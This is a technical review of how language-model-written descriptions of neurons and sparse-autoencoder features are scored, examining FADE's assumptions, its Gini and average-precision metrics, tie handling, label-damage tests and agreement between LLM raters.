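# Scoring the descriptions of language-model features: the assumptions of classifier-like reading, linearity and causality

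## Features, their descriptions and the four assumptions

In automated interpretability, one language model writes short descriptions of the numbers inside another, and a scoring procedure measures how well each description fits. A typical description is a phrase such as "the word 'all'" or "references to trouble". A single model can hold hundreds of thousands of these numbers, too many for people to do this work by hand. There are also no known correct descriptions to compare against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing failed descriptions, lists this first among the obstacles to checking them. Scoring therefore has to start from assumptions about how concepts appear in text and how a model's internals respond to them. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) states four such assumptions for its own scoring framework and adds that they "will not always hold".

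### Neurons, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Part of each layer is a block of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs one number per token. A feature is any single number of this kind, computed for each token, and its value on a given token is its activation. When the activation is clearly above zero, researchers say the feature fires.

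Neurons are hard to describe because most of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Puri and colleagues found that neuron 5183 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, fires on names such as "Brittney" and "Bernstein", on the word "is" in certain contexts, and on some patterns of computer code.

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual remedy. It is a small network that researchers train separately, on the vectors from one place in the model, to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions out of a large learned set. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define its two halves, the encoder and the decoder, as

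$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder takes a vector $x$ with $n$ entries and produces a much longer list $f(x)$ with $M$ entries. Each entry is one SAE feature. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero; in the variant that Lieberum and colleagues used, it leaves a value alone if it exceeds a learned threshold and zeroes it otherwise, with a separate threshold for each feature. The decoder then rebuilds $x$ by adding up the columns of $W_{dec}$, one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training minimises

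$$\lVert x - \hat{x}(f(x)) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the left term is the error of the rebuilt vector, the right term counts the non-zero features, and $\lambda$ sets the price of using one more. The count is what makes the features selective. Typically under 1% of them are active on any input, according to Kim and colleagues, who give as examples a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and another that fires on misspellings such as "freind" and "recieve".

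That training objective rewards an accurate copy and few active features, but has no term for concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out that recovering a particular structure inside the model is a separate matter that needs its own test. Lieberum and colleagues distinguish the SAE's units, which they call "latents", from the meaningful components that the model is supposed to contain, which they call "features". Most other authors use "feature" for both.

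Steering means changing a feature's activation, or adding its direction to the model's vectors, while the model generates text. It shows how the feature affects the output, whereas activations show only what the feature responds to.

### From activating texts to a description

The method goes back to 2023, when Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 write and then score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and far smaller model. Over 1,000 neurons received explanations that scored at least 0.8, which meant that, according to GPT-4, the text accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activity. The vast majority scored poorly. The team also warned that its explanations described a correlation with the input text and did not cover what a neuron does later in the model.

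Later pipelines follow the same order. Puri and colleagues, for example, published several descriptions of feature 1139 of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google. They ran a large body of text through the model and, for each feature, kept the 1,000 sentences with the highest peak activation, about 0.001% of the total. They drew 5, 15 or 50 of these at random, depending on the experiment, and passed them, with the active tokens highlighted, to a second, larger language model, the explainer. They prompted it to give the concept common to the highlighted tokens in very few words, or to reply "NO CONCEPT FOUND" if the sentences shared no theme. For feature 1139, the explainer returned "Activation of 'into' and 'trouble' indicating situations leading to problem".

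Other methods described the same feature differently. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, lists "references to problematic situations or conflicts that cause trouble". A simple word-frequency statistic gave "trouble". Another method, which ignores the input and lists the words that the feature's direction makes more likely, gave a list beginning with "troubles, difficulties, problems". All of these are reasonable, and a person looking at a few example sentences would struggle to choose between them. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis about a feature's behaviour. Some of these descriptions are hypotheses about what activates the feature, while the last is about what the feature promotes.

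The description also depends on which example excerpts are used to write it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, showed their explainer 40 excerpts of 32 tokens per feature. Excerpts from the top of the activation range led to concise, specific descriptions that missed the weaker activations. Sampling at random from a broader range captured more of the feature's behaviour, but sometimes captured the strongest cases less well. Sampling evenly from each tenth of the range could make the description too broad to be useful.

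### Ways of scoring a description

Scoring methods fall into a few families:

- Simulation: a language model reads the description and predicts the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true values. Bills and colleagues introduced it.
- Judging fit: a language model reads the description and a text, and decides whether the text matches (Paulo and colleagues call this detection) or whether certain marked tokens match (fuzzing).
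- Generation: a language model writes new texts from the description, and the researcher measures whether they activate the feature.
- Steering: the researcher changes the feature while the model writes, and checks whether the described concept appears more often.

Only steering tests a feature's effect on the model's output. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguished input from output early, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their "observational mode" tests whether a neuron activates on all and only the texts that refer to a concept, and their "intervention mode" tests whether the neuron carries the concept's causal effect. What activates a feature can differ from what it causes. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of what activates it.

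A high score can also come from the way the test was put together. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating examples were windows of 17 tokens cut around the strongest activation, so the peak was usually in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and on non-activating examples) of 0.979. The language models that did the original scoring reached 0.838. This comparison is uncertain because the stored data do not include the marks, and Chen had to reconstruct them from the software. If the marks on the non-activating examples are placed at random, the rule's balanced accuracy drops to 0.880. Chen found no signs that the language models had used the shortcut, but only 16 items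 per scorer could have revealed it. A sensible precaution is to report a score next to the best result that a rule can get without the description. FADE's raters see whole sentences without marks, so they do not have this cue.

### FADE's parts, models and data

FADE (Feature Alignment to Description Evaluation), developed mostly by researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin, is designed to cover both the input and the output side and to work for both neurons and SAE features. It has three components. The subject model is the language model that contains the features. The natural dataset is a large collection of ordinary text, ideally close to what the subject model was trained on. The evaluating LLM writes texts that express a concept and rates existing texts for the concept on a short scale, which people would otherwise have to do.

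From these, Puri and colleagues compute four scores:

- Clarity measures how reliably texts that the evaluating LLM writes from the description activate the feature more than ordinary texts do.
- Responsiveness measures how well the feature's activation separates natural texts that contain the concept from natural texts that do not.
- Purity measures how exclusively the feature's strong activations fall on texts that contain the concept.
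- Faithfulness measures how far steering the feature can raise the share of generated texts that contain the concept.

The experiments used three sets of features: neurons of Gemma-2-2b, mostly from layer 20; features of two Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20, one with about 16,000 features and one with about 65,000; and neurons from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each comparison used 1,000 features drawn at random from a single layer. The evaluating LLM was GPT-4o mini unless the authors state otherwise. The text came from a version of the Pile without the copyrighted parts. The Pile is a large public collection of web pages, scientific papers, court opinions, code and other sources. For writing descriptions, the authors took about 6 GB of text, cut it into sentences, and removed duplicates, the shortest and longest 5%, and sentences made up only of numbers or symbols, which left 88.7 million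 sentences. For scoring, they used another 5.4 million sentences from the part of the Pile reserved for testing.

The averages come from small 2024 models, mostly from one layer of each, so they are only a guide to how the scores behave. For the smaller Gemma Scope SAE, descriptions from the authors' own pipeline averaged 0.57 on clarity, 0.78 on responsiveness, 0.69 on purity and 0.17 on faithfulness. For the Gemma-2-2b neurons on the same layer, the figures were 0.67, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.01, so the scores evidently measure different things.

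*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses FADE's scores to compare ordinary descriptions with descriptions in a formal pattern language, and *SharedSAE* (2026) applies them to one set of SAE features shared across several language models. Boggust and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that an overly broad description scores low on clarity, because the evaluating LLM writes texts that don't activate the feature, while an overly narrow one scores low on responsiveness and purity, because it leaves out texts that do. In FADE, for example, a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" was given the overly broad description "belt", which scored low on clarity and high on the other two measures. But Puri and colleagues also show a feature whose description was so broad that responsiveness and purity fell as well, so low scores on those two measures don't always mean that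 a description is too narrow.

### The four assumptions

Puri and colleagues number their assumptions and give each a name:

1. Binary concept expression: a concept is "either present in a text sequence or absent".
2. Concept sparsity: a concept "appears only rarely in natural datasets", although a large enough dataset will contain some representative examples.
3. Feature reactivity: a feature that encodes a concept reacts to it, with activations "significantly stronger" on texts that contain the concept than on texts that do not.
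4. Causality: a feature influences the model's output, so that modifying its activation leads to predictable changes in how much concept-related content the model writes.

The input-side measures rest mainly on binary concept expression and feature reactivity. Together, the authors write, these assumptions make it possible to treat a feature's activations as the output of a "classifier" for the concept. A spam filter, for comparison, gives every email a number, and anyone who knows which emails are spam can check whether those emails received the higher numbers. Under binary concept expression, every text either has the concept or lacks it. If concepts were only ever present to some degree, there would be no fixed answers to check the activations against. Under feature reactivity, the feature should activate more strongly on texts with the concept. If it could encode the concept without doing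 so, a poor ranking would not count against the description. Given both assumptions, the standard measures for classifiers apply, and clarity, responsiveness and purity are all measures of that sort.

Paulo and colleagues also speak of a binary classifier, but for them the classifier is the description, and a good one lets a reader predict whether a text will activate the feature. In FADE the classifier is the feature, and its activation has to predict whether a text contains the concept. If a text activates the feature but lacks the concept, FADE counts a false alarm by the feature, while Paulo and colleagues count a case the description missed. Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) in one therefore corresponds to recall (the share of true cases found) in the other, which matters when comparing their figures.

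The authors call feature reactivity a strong assumption, and argue that it will hold especially for SAEs, whose activations are zero on most texts. However, these zeros show only that an SAE feature is selective, not that it selects the concept in its description.

The sentence about the classifier is accompanied by an unnumbered expectation that, for the metrics to work, a feature should encode the concept "linearly in its activations". Because a feature is a single number, this in practice only requires that one threshold separate texts with the concept from texts without it. A feature that took middling values on legal texts, and either very high or very low values on all other texts, would carry full information about whether a text is legal. But no single threshold would recover that information, and FADE would give the description "legal texts" a poor score. The expectation is related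 to the broader linear representation hypothesis, that models encode concepts as directions in their internal vector space. That hypothesis is one of the reasons for building SAEs.

Puri and colleagues explicitly link assumptions to scores only for the classifier reading. The other entries in this table follow from how each score works.

| Score | Binary concept expression | Concept sparsity | Feature reactivity | Causality |
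|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Texts written from the description count as having the concept | Ordinary texts can stand in for texts without it | Texts with the concept should activate the feature more | Not needed |
| Responsiveness | Each rated text counts as with or without the concept | The dataset must contain some examples | Texts with the concept should activate the feature more | Not needed |
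| Purity | Same ratings as responsiveness | The dataset must contain some examples | Strong activations should fall only on the concept | Not needed |
| Faithfulness | Each generated text counts as with or without the concept | The concept is rare without steering, so its share has room to rise | Not needed | Changing the feature should change how often the concept appears |

Binary concept expression is the only assumption that every score needs in full. Causality is separate from the other assumptions because a feature can be an excellent classifier for a concept even if it has no effect on what the model writes.

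Taken strictly, feature reactivity also implies that a feature should fire strongly for only one concept, which would rule out most neurons from the start. Scoring uses a looser version, in which a feature may encode several topics, even entirely unrelated ones, as long as the description covers them all. A "concept" is then whatever the description says, so "names beginning with Br, the word 'is' in some contexts, and certain code patterns" would count as a single concept.

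Neuron 5183 has been given two descriptions, each covering only part of what the neuron fires on. An earlier pipeline, by the research organisation Transluce, described it as firing on names like "Bryson" and "Brianna". That description scored 0.77 on Transluce's simulation-based metric and did well in FADE on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero because so many of the neuron's strong activations fall on other things. The description from Puri and colleagues' pipeline was about the word "is", and it had lower clarity and responsiveness but much higher purity.

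The tolerance for several concepts is therefore hard to benefit from in practice, because Puri and colleagues prompt the explainer in their own pipeline for one common concept in very few words. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) changed that step in *Circuit Insights*, a later paper from the same group. They cluster a feature's activating texts by which earlier parts of the model caused the activation, have the explainer describe each cluster separately, and then merge the results into one description.

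## A feature's activation read as the output of a classifier

When FADE treats a feature as a classifier, it uses the feature's peak activation in a text as the output, so a text can count as strongly activating even if the feature fires on only one word. The evaluating LLM labels each text as containing the concept or not, and FADE uses that label as the correct answer. Labelling errors affect every score below, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if we first assume the labels are right.

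### Thresholds, precision and recall

A classifier that outputs numbers needs a threshold to give yes-or-no answers, and its precision and recall depend on that threshold. Precision is the share of texts scoring at or above the threshold that contain the concept. Recall is the share of texts containing the concept that score at or above the threshold.

In an example with nine texts, the four that contain the concept activate the feature at 9, 7, 6 and 2, and the other five activate it at 5, 3, 1, 0 and 0.

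| Threshold | Texts at or above it | Of these, with the concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 9 | 4 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

A threshold of 6 produces no false alarms but misses one of the four concept texts, while a threshold of 2 catches all four but produces two false alarms. Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured precision and recall at a single threshold, so their result depends on their choice of threshold. Puri and colleagues avoid this choice by using scores that cover every threshold.

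Purity is one of these scores. It is the average precision,

$$AP(A_c, A_n) = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $A_c$ holds the activations on concept texts, $A_n$ holds the activations on the other texts, and $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall at the $j$-th threshold, going from the highest down. A threshold adds to the sum only if recall rises there, which happens only when it reaches another concept text. In the example, recall rises by 0.25 at each of the thresholds 9, 7, 6 and 2, so the average precision is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.67) = 0.92. A feature that has nothing to do with the concept scores around the share of concept texts in the sample, which is 0.44 here, so a purity figure is hard to interpret without that share.

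### The absolute Gini coefficient

Clarity and responsiveness use a different formula, the absolute Gini coefficient:

$$G_{abs}(A_c, A_n) = \left|\,2\cdot\frac{\sum_{a_c \in A_c}\sum_{a_n \in A_n}\mathbf{1}[a_c > a_n]}{|A_c|\cdot|A_n|} - 1\,\right|$$

The double sum counts the pairs of a concept text and a non-concept text in which the concept text has the higher activation, and dividing by the total number of pairs gives their share. The nine texts form 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The activations 9, 7 and 6 are each higher than all five of the others, and 2 is higher than three of them, which makes 18 pairs out of 20, or 0.9. The Gini coefficient is therefore |2 × 0.9 − 1| = 0.8.

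The preprint uses the same notation for the sizes of the two sets as for the number of non-zero entries in the SAE training objective. Here the notation must mean the number of texts, including those with zero activation. If it meant the number of non-zero activations, the example would score 2, but the maximum score is supposed to be 1.

The share of pairs is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots recall at each threshold against the share of other texts that also reach the threshold. It equals the probability that a random concept text activates the feature more than a random text without the concept. FADE's formula is thus |2·AUC − 1|, which Boggust and colleagues describe as a rescaling of the AUC. This moves chance level from 0.5 to 0. Puri and colleagues run the computationally demanding steering test only on features that score at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness. A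 score of 0.5 under this formula corresponds to an AUC of 0.75 when concept texts tend to activate the feature more than other texts do.

The AUC and average precision depend only on the order of the activations. A feature that activates at 0.02 on every concept text and at 0.01 on every other text would get a perfect score on both. Puri and colleagues say that feature reactivity requires "significantly stronger" activations on concept texts, but neither score depends on how much stronger they are.

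### Ties at zero

SAE features have an activation of exactly zero on most texts, so many pairs are ties. The usual definition of the AUC counts a tie as half a pair, but the formula in the FADE preprint counts only pairs in which the concept text's activation is strictly higher.

Suppose four concept texts activate a feature at 8, 5, 0 and 0, and four other texts leave it at zero. The concept text has the higher activation in 8 of the 16 pairs, and the other 8 pairs are ties. The printed formula gives a share of 0.5 and a Gini coefficient of 0, as if the feature carried no information about the concept. If ties count as half, the share is 12/16 = 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.5.

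The printed formula gives a perfect score to a feature that doesn't activate on any text. No concept text has a strictly higher activation than another text, so the share is 0 and the score is |0 − 1| = 1. If ties count as half, the same feature scores 0. Average precision avoids this problem as long as all tied texts enter at the same threshold. It is 0.75 in the example with four concept texts, and for the feature that never activates it equals the proportion of concept texts in the sample.

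The paper doesn't say how ties count, so it's unclear what the released software computes. The published results fit better with counting each tie as half a pair. Puri and colleagues found a cluster of SAE features with low clarity, which they attribute to descriptions that were not precise enough to strongly activate those features. If none of the written texts activated a feature, the printed formula would give it a clarity of 1. If ties count half, and the feature is zero on 95% of ordinary texts, its clarity would be 0.05. The software therefore probably counts ties as half, but anyone who rebuilds the score from the printed formula could give high scores to the worst descriptions.

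### Concepts that lower the activation

The formula takes an absolute value because a neuron can encode a concept negatively, with lower activations when the concept is present. Puri and colleagues criticise earlier input-side methods for looking mainly at positive correlations and so overlooking such neurons. If a neuron's activation is lower on every concept text than on every other text, its AUC is 0, which gives −1 before the absolute value is taken and 1 after.

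Average precision has no such correction. Suppose a neuron's activations are −9 and −7 on two concept texts and 1, 0 and −1 on three others. Its Gini coefficient is 1, but its average precision is only 0.33 because the concept texts rank last. If we take absolute values first, the activations become 9 and 7 on the concept texts and 1, 0 and 1 on the others, and both scores are 1. Puri and colleagues use the largest absolute activation in each text to choose which texts to rate, but they don't specify whether they also compute the scores from these values.

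Because FADE takes the absolute value, a description can score high on responsiveness by naming what a feature does *not* respond to, such as "computer code" for a feature that fires on nearly all prose but not on code. The absolute value also stops chance results from averaging out to zero, since an AUC slightly below 0.5 counts the same as one slightly above it. FADE draws a second batch of texts if the first contains fewer than 15 with the concept. With 15 concept texts, 485 others and no ties, a description unrelated to the neuron would score about 0.12 on average, so small differences near the bottom of the scale mean little.

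### Why FADE needs two scores

Responsiveness and purity are both necessary, even though they use the same rated texts. To see how they differ, suppose a feature fires with equal strength on 100 of 10,000 texts and not at all on the rest. The table compares four descriptions of this feature, assuming that every text is labeled correctly.

| Description | Concept texts | Of these, activating | Gini, ties count half | Gini as printed | Average precision |
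|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Covers half of the activating texts | 50 | 50 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.50 |
| Twice too broad | 200 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Unrelated | 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The description that covers half of the activating texts leaves 9,950 texts without the concept. The feature does not fire on 9,900 of them and fires on the other 50, which tie with the concept texts. The AUC is therefore (9,900 + 25)/9,950 = 0.9975, and the Gini coefficient is 0.995. The 50 false alarms barely lower the AUC because they are a small share of the 9,950 texts without the concept, but precision falls to 0.5 because they are half of the 100 texts on which the feature fires.

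The description that is twice as broad as it should be adds 100 texts on which the feature does not activate. These tie with all 9,800 texts outside the concept, so the AUC is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 and the Gini coefficient is 0.5. Average precision also drops to about 0.5, because precision is perfect for the first half of the concept texts but falls to 0.02 when the threshold drops to zero to include the rest.

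Average precision alone can't distinguish a description that is too narrow from one that is too broad, but the Gini coefficient can. If it is near 1 while average precision is low, the description is too narrow, because the feature also responds to things other than the described concept, as a polysemantic neuron does. If both are low, the description is too broad and includes texts on which the feature doesn't fire.

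This differs from the rule of thumb in Boggust and colleagues, who group responsiveness with the measures that fall when a description is too narrow and stay high when it is slightly too broad. In the table, the narrow description barely changes the Gini coefficient, and the broad one halves it. FADE's sampling explains part of the disagreement. It rates 500 texts per feature, 50 from the strongest activations and the rest spread over four ranges of activation. Texts that activate the feature make up a much larger part of this sample than of the full 10,000, and the extra texts covered by a broad description rarely appear. On such a sample, the description that is twice too broad would score above 0.9 on both responsiveness and purity, in line with the rule of thumb. The narrow one would still have high responsiveness and a purity of about 0.5. High responsiveness with low purity is therefore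 a fairly good sign that the description leaves something out, but high scores on both don't rule out a description that is too broad.

Clarity can show that a description is too broad. If a description is twice as broad as it should be, and about half of the texts the evaluating LLM writes from it activate the feature, clarity is about 0.5 no matter how FADE samples the natural texts.

Average precision would be a poor measure of clarity. FADE compares the written texts with its whole evaluation dataset of 5.4 million sentences, none of which the evaluating LLM has checked for the concept at this stage. Suppose one sentence in a thousand contains the concept and activates the feature as strongly as the written texts do. The Gini coefficient could still reach 0.999, but with 200 written texts, average precision would be about 0.04, because more than 5,000 natural sentences would wrongly count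 as false positives. Puri and colleagues likewise call the Gini coefficient robust to concept texts that occasionally turn up in the natural dataset.

### Testing the scores with damaged labels

A broader comparison also shows the weakness of the AUC for narrow descriptions. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) expressed 18 metrics in a common framework, NeuronEval, as functions of two lists, the unit's activations and the concept labels. They deliberately damaged correct labels and checked whether each metric went down.

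The missing-labels test removed each positive label with a probability of one half, to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test added positive labels to random inputs until there were about twice as many, to imitate a description that is too general. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The tests covered real neurons from vision and language models, in eight settings, and simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The paper treats passing as necessary for a reliable metric but not sufficient.

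Oikarinen and colleagues use precision and recall as Paulo and colleagues do, which is the reverse of their meanings in FADE. In one of their examples, a neuron fires only on the three pets among six pictures of animals. They give the description "animal" a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. Under FADE's definitions, the precision would be 1 and the recall 0.5.

The same swap gives two versions of the AUC. The version they call "AUC" measures how well the concept labels predict which inputs activate the neuron. "Inverse AUC" measures how well the activation separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it, counting ties as half. FADE's clarity and responsiveness use this second version, apart from the absolute value. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, also has two versions, and FADE's purity corresponds to "Inverse AUPRC".

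The table gives the percentage of neurons whose score fell, for the five metrics that passed, the two that correspond to FADE's, and two others for comparison.

| Metric | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 |
| F1-score | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
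| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 |
| Inverse AUC (clarity, responsiveness) | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| Inverse AUPRC (purity) | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 |

The F1-score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union is the number of inputs that both have the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that have the concept, activate the neuron, or both.

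FADE's version of the AUC clearly fails the missing-labels test. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this mainly to rare concepts, and the earlier example shows how it happens. For a feature that fires on a small fraction $f$ of texts, removing half of the labels lowers the AUC by about $f/4$. If the feature fires on one text in a hundred, the drop is 0.0025, which is large enough to pass. If it fires on fewer than about 0.4% of texts, the drop is below 0.001 and the metric fails.

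Purity performs much better. Oikarinen and colleagues call Inverse AUPRC borderline because it failed for simulated neurons only when the data were perfectly balanced, with the concept in half of the inputs. Few SAE features come close to that balance. The two scores also complement each other, because removing labels lowers purity and adding labels lowers responsiveness.

The failure is less of a problem for FADE's clarity score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when a language model writes the positive examples, some of the natural texts also contain the concept but aren't labeled as containing it. A score that changes little when labels are missing is then desirable, though they still advise against relying on it alone. They suggest combining it with a measurement on existing data, which FADE's other input-side scores provide.

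A second comparison is less favourable to purity. Oikarinen and colleagues took neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier, and scored each one against a set of candidate explanations that included the correct one. They measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84, Inverse AUC 0.76 and Inverse AUPRC 0.69. One reason may be that the baseline for average precision is the concept's share of the inputs, so a wrong explanation that names a common concept has a higher baseline than one that names a rare concept. This matters less in FADE's comparisons between methods, which usually compare several descriptions of the same features, than it does for anyone who uses purity to pick one description from a long list.

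### Simulation scores compared with FADE's scores

Correlation, which simulation scoring uses, did best in both comparisons. However, it passed the label tests only when Oikarinen and colleagues did not oversample strong activations. Bills and colleagues used top-and-random sampling, which takes some texts from the strongest activations and the rest at random. When Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, correlation failed the extra-labels test. Oversampling strong activations brings the score closer to a count of how many strongly activating texts fit the description, and a description that is too broad does well on such a count. Puri and colleagues likewise remark that simulation scoring tends to favour broad, high-level explanations.

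Puri and colleagues compared simulation scores with FADE's, using Transluce's descriptions of neurons in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Transluce generated these descriptions with an explainer it had trained on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues scored a random sample of these neurons with FADE and then looked separately at the 10% with the highest simulation scores. This top 10% had only marginally higher clarity and responsiveness, and lower purity, so a high simulation score did not mean that a description was good overall.

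One example is neuron 5183, whose Transluce description mentioned only one group of its triggers. Such a neuron can easily score high on responsiveness and very low on purity. If 15 of 500 rated texts have the concept, and the neuron fires equally strongly on those 15 and on 85 others, responsiveness is 0.82 and purity is 0.15. The bias towards broad descriptions can't explain this case, since the description was too narrow. The simulation test may have included few of the neuron's other triggers, because Transluce worked with chat logs and web pages, while FADE used the Pile.

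The descriptions that Puri and colleagues generated for the same neurons had slightly lower clarity and much higher responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to Transluce's training, since the simulation score is closer to clarity than to the other two measures. But the comparison favours their own pipeline, because they generated its descriptions from another part of the text collection they used for scoring and had refined its prompts using FADE. They acknowledge that differences between the datasets may explain part of the gap.

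The lower purity of the top tenth is better evidence, because Transluce's pipeline produced all of those descriptions, and Puri and colleagues scored them on the same text. However, the evidence comes from about 100 neurons in one layer of one model.

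## Labelling and sampling the test text: concepts as present or absent, and as rare

### From three ratings to two classes

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. In FADE they come from the evaluating LLM. Puri and colleagues send it the description with 15 sentences at a time, and it rates each sentence 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is expressed vaguely or partially, and 2 if it is unambiguously present. They instruct the LLM to choose the lower rating when it is uncertain.

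They then discard every sentence rated 1. The remaining sentences satisfy binary concept expression by construction, even if the concept itself comes in degrees.

Suppose a feature activates at 9 and 7 on two sentences rated 2; at 5, 4 and 2 on three sentences rated 1; and at 3, 1 and 0 on three sentences rated 0. The scores depend on how we treat the sentences rated 1.

| Sentences rated 1 | Pairs in which the concept text is higher | Gini | Average precision |
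|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Counted as present | 14 of 15 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Counted as absent | 12 of 12 | 1 | 1 |

The loss in the second row comes from a single pair, in which a partial example at 2 ranks below a sentence at 3 that lacks the concept. Dropping the partial examples removes cases like this, so the test gets easier.

It also removes a lot of text. In one experiment, GPT-4o gave 243,233 ratings of 0, 24,766 ratings of 1 and 19,716 ratings of 2, so more than half of the sentences with any trace of the concept were partial examples. These sentences could help to choose between two similar descriptions, such as "trouble" and "into trouble", but ratings of 1 are also the least reliable.

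### How well the raters agree

That experiment compared cheaper LLMs with GPT-4o as evaluators, using Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope features. The table shows the percentage of ratings for which each model gave the same rating as GPT-4o.

| Model | GPT-4o's 0s | GPT-4o's 1s | GPT-4o's 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 63.8 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.4 | 9.9 | 70.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0 | 14.6 | 85.6 |
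| Llama-3.3-70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 88.7 | 31.5 | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4 | 44.8 | 79.3 |

Puri and colleagues conclude that models smaller than Llama-3.1-8B are probably not good enough. They also list a "valid" percentage for each model, which they describe as the share of samples classified correctly. For Llama-3.2-1B this is 8.8%, lower than its agreement on any of the three classes, so it can't be an average of them. It is more likely the share of ratings in a usable format.

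GPT-4o mini, which did the rating in most of the other experiments, disagreed with GPT-4o on 6.6% of the 0s, or about 16,000 sentences. The two models agreed on only about 15,600 of the 2s. If GPT-4o mini rated those 16,000 sentences 1, they are excluded and do no harm. If it rated them all 2, more than half of its concept texts would be wrong by GPT-4o's standard. The published figures don't separate these two cases, although the instruction to rate conservatively makes a 1 more likely. Llama-3.3-70B agreed with GPT-4o on more of the 2s but disagreed on about 27,500 of the 0s, so it isn't clearly the better rater.

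The comparison measures agreement between language models, which may make the same mistakes. For example, Puri and colleagues suggest that an LLM might name only the concept when a feature responds to it in English text, but mention the language when a feature responds to the same concept in another language. Two models with this bias would agree with each other.

### Concepts that come in degrees

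A description such as "the word 'all'" suits a yes-or-no label, because the word is either in the sentence or not. Irony, formality and praise are harder to label this way. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) includes a test on Yelp reviews rated from one to five stars. One-star reviews were the easiest for a linear classifier to separate from the rest, and four-star reviews were the hardest. A likely reason is that four-star reviews have neighbours on both sides, while one-star reviews are at the end of the scale. A feature that tracks how positive a review is could score well on the description "very negative reviews" and badly on "fairly positive reviews", even though both refer to the same scale.

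Kim and colleagues write that an SAE feature's activation can be used to measure how strong a concept is in the input. FADE doesn't test this, because it compares sentences rated 2 with sentences rated 0, and the order of activations within either group doesn't affect its scores. Simulation scoring does take degree into account, since the simulator predicts a value between 0 and 10 for each token.

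FADE's ratings would allow a simple test, without further labelling, of whether a feature's activation rises with the strength of the concept. In the example above, the sentences rated 2 activate the feature more than those rated 1 in all 6 pairs, and the sentences rated 1 activate it more than those rated 0 in 8 of 9 pairs. The Gini coefficients are 1 and 0.78, so this feature's activation mostly does rise with the strength of the concept. A feature that only detects clear cases would have a Gini coefficient near 0 in the second comparison.

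### Reducing a sentence to its strongest token

Each rating covers a whole sentence, so FADE uses only the feature's strongest activation among the sentence's tokens. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which presents a tool for inspecting the features of text classifiers, also uses the strongest activation when several tokens activate a feature.

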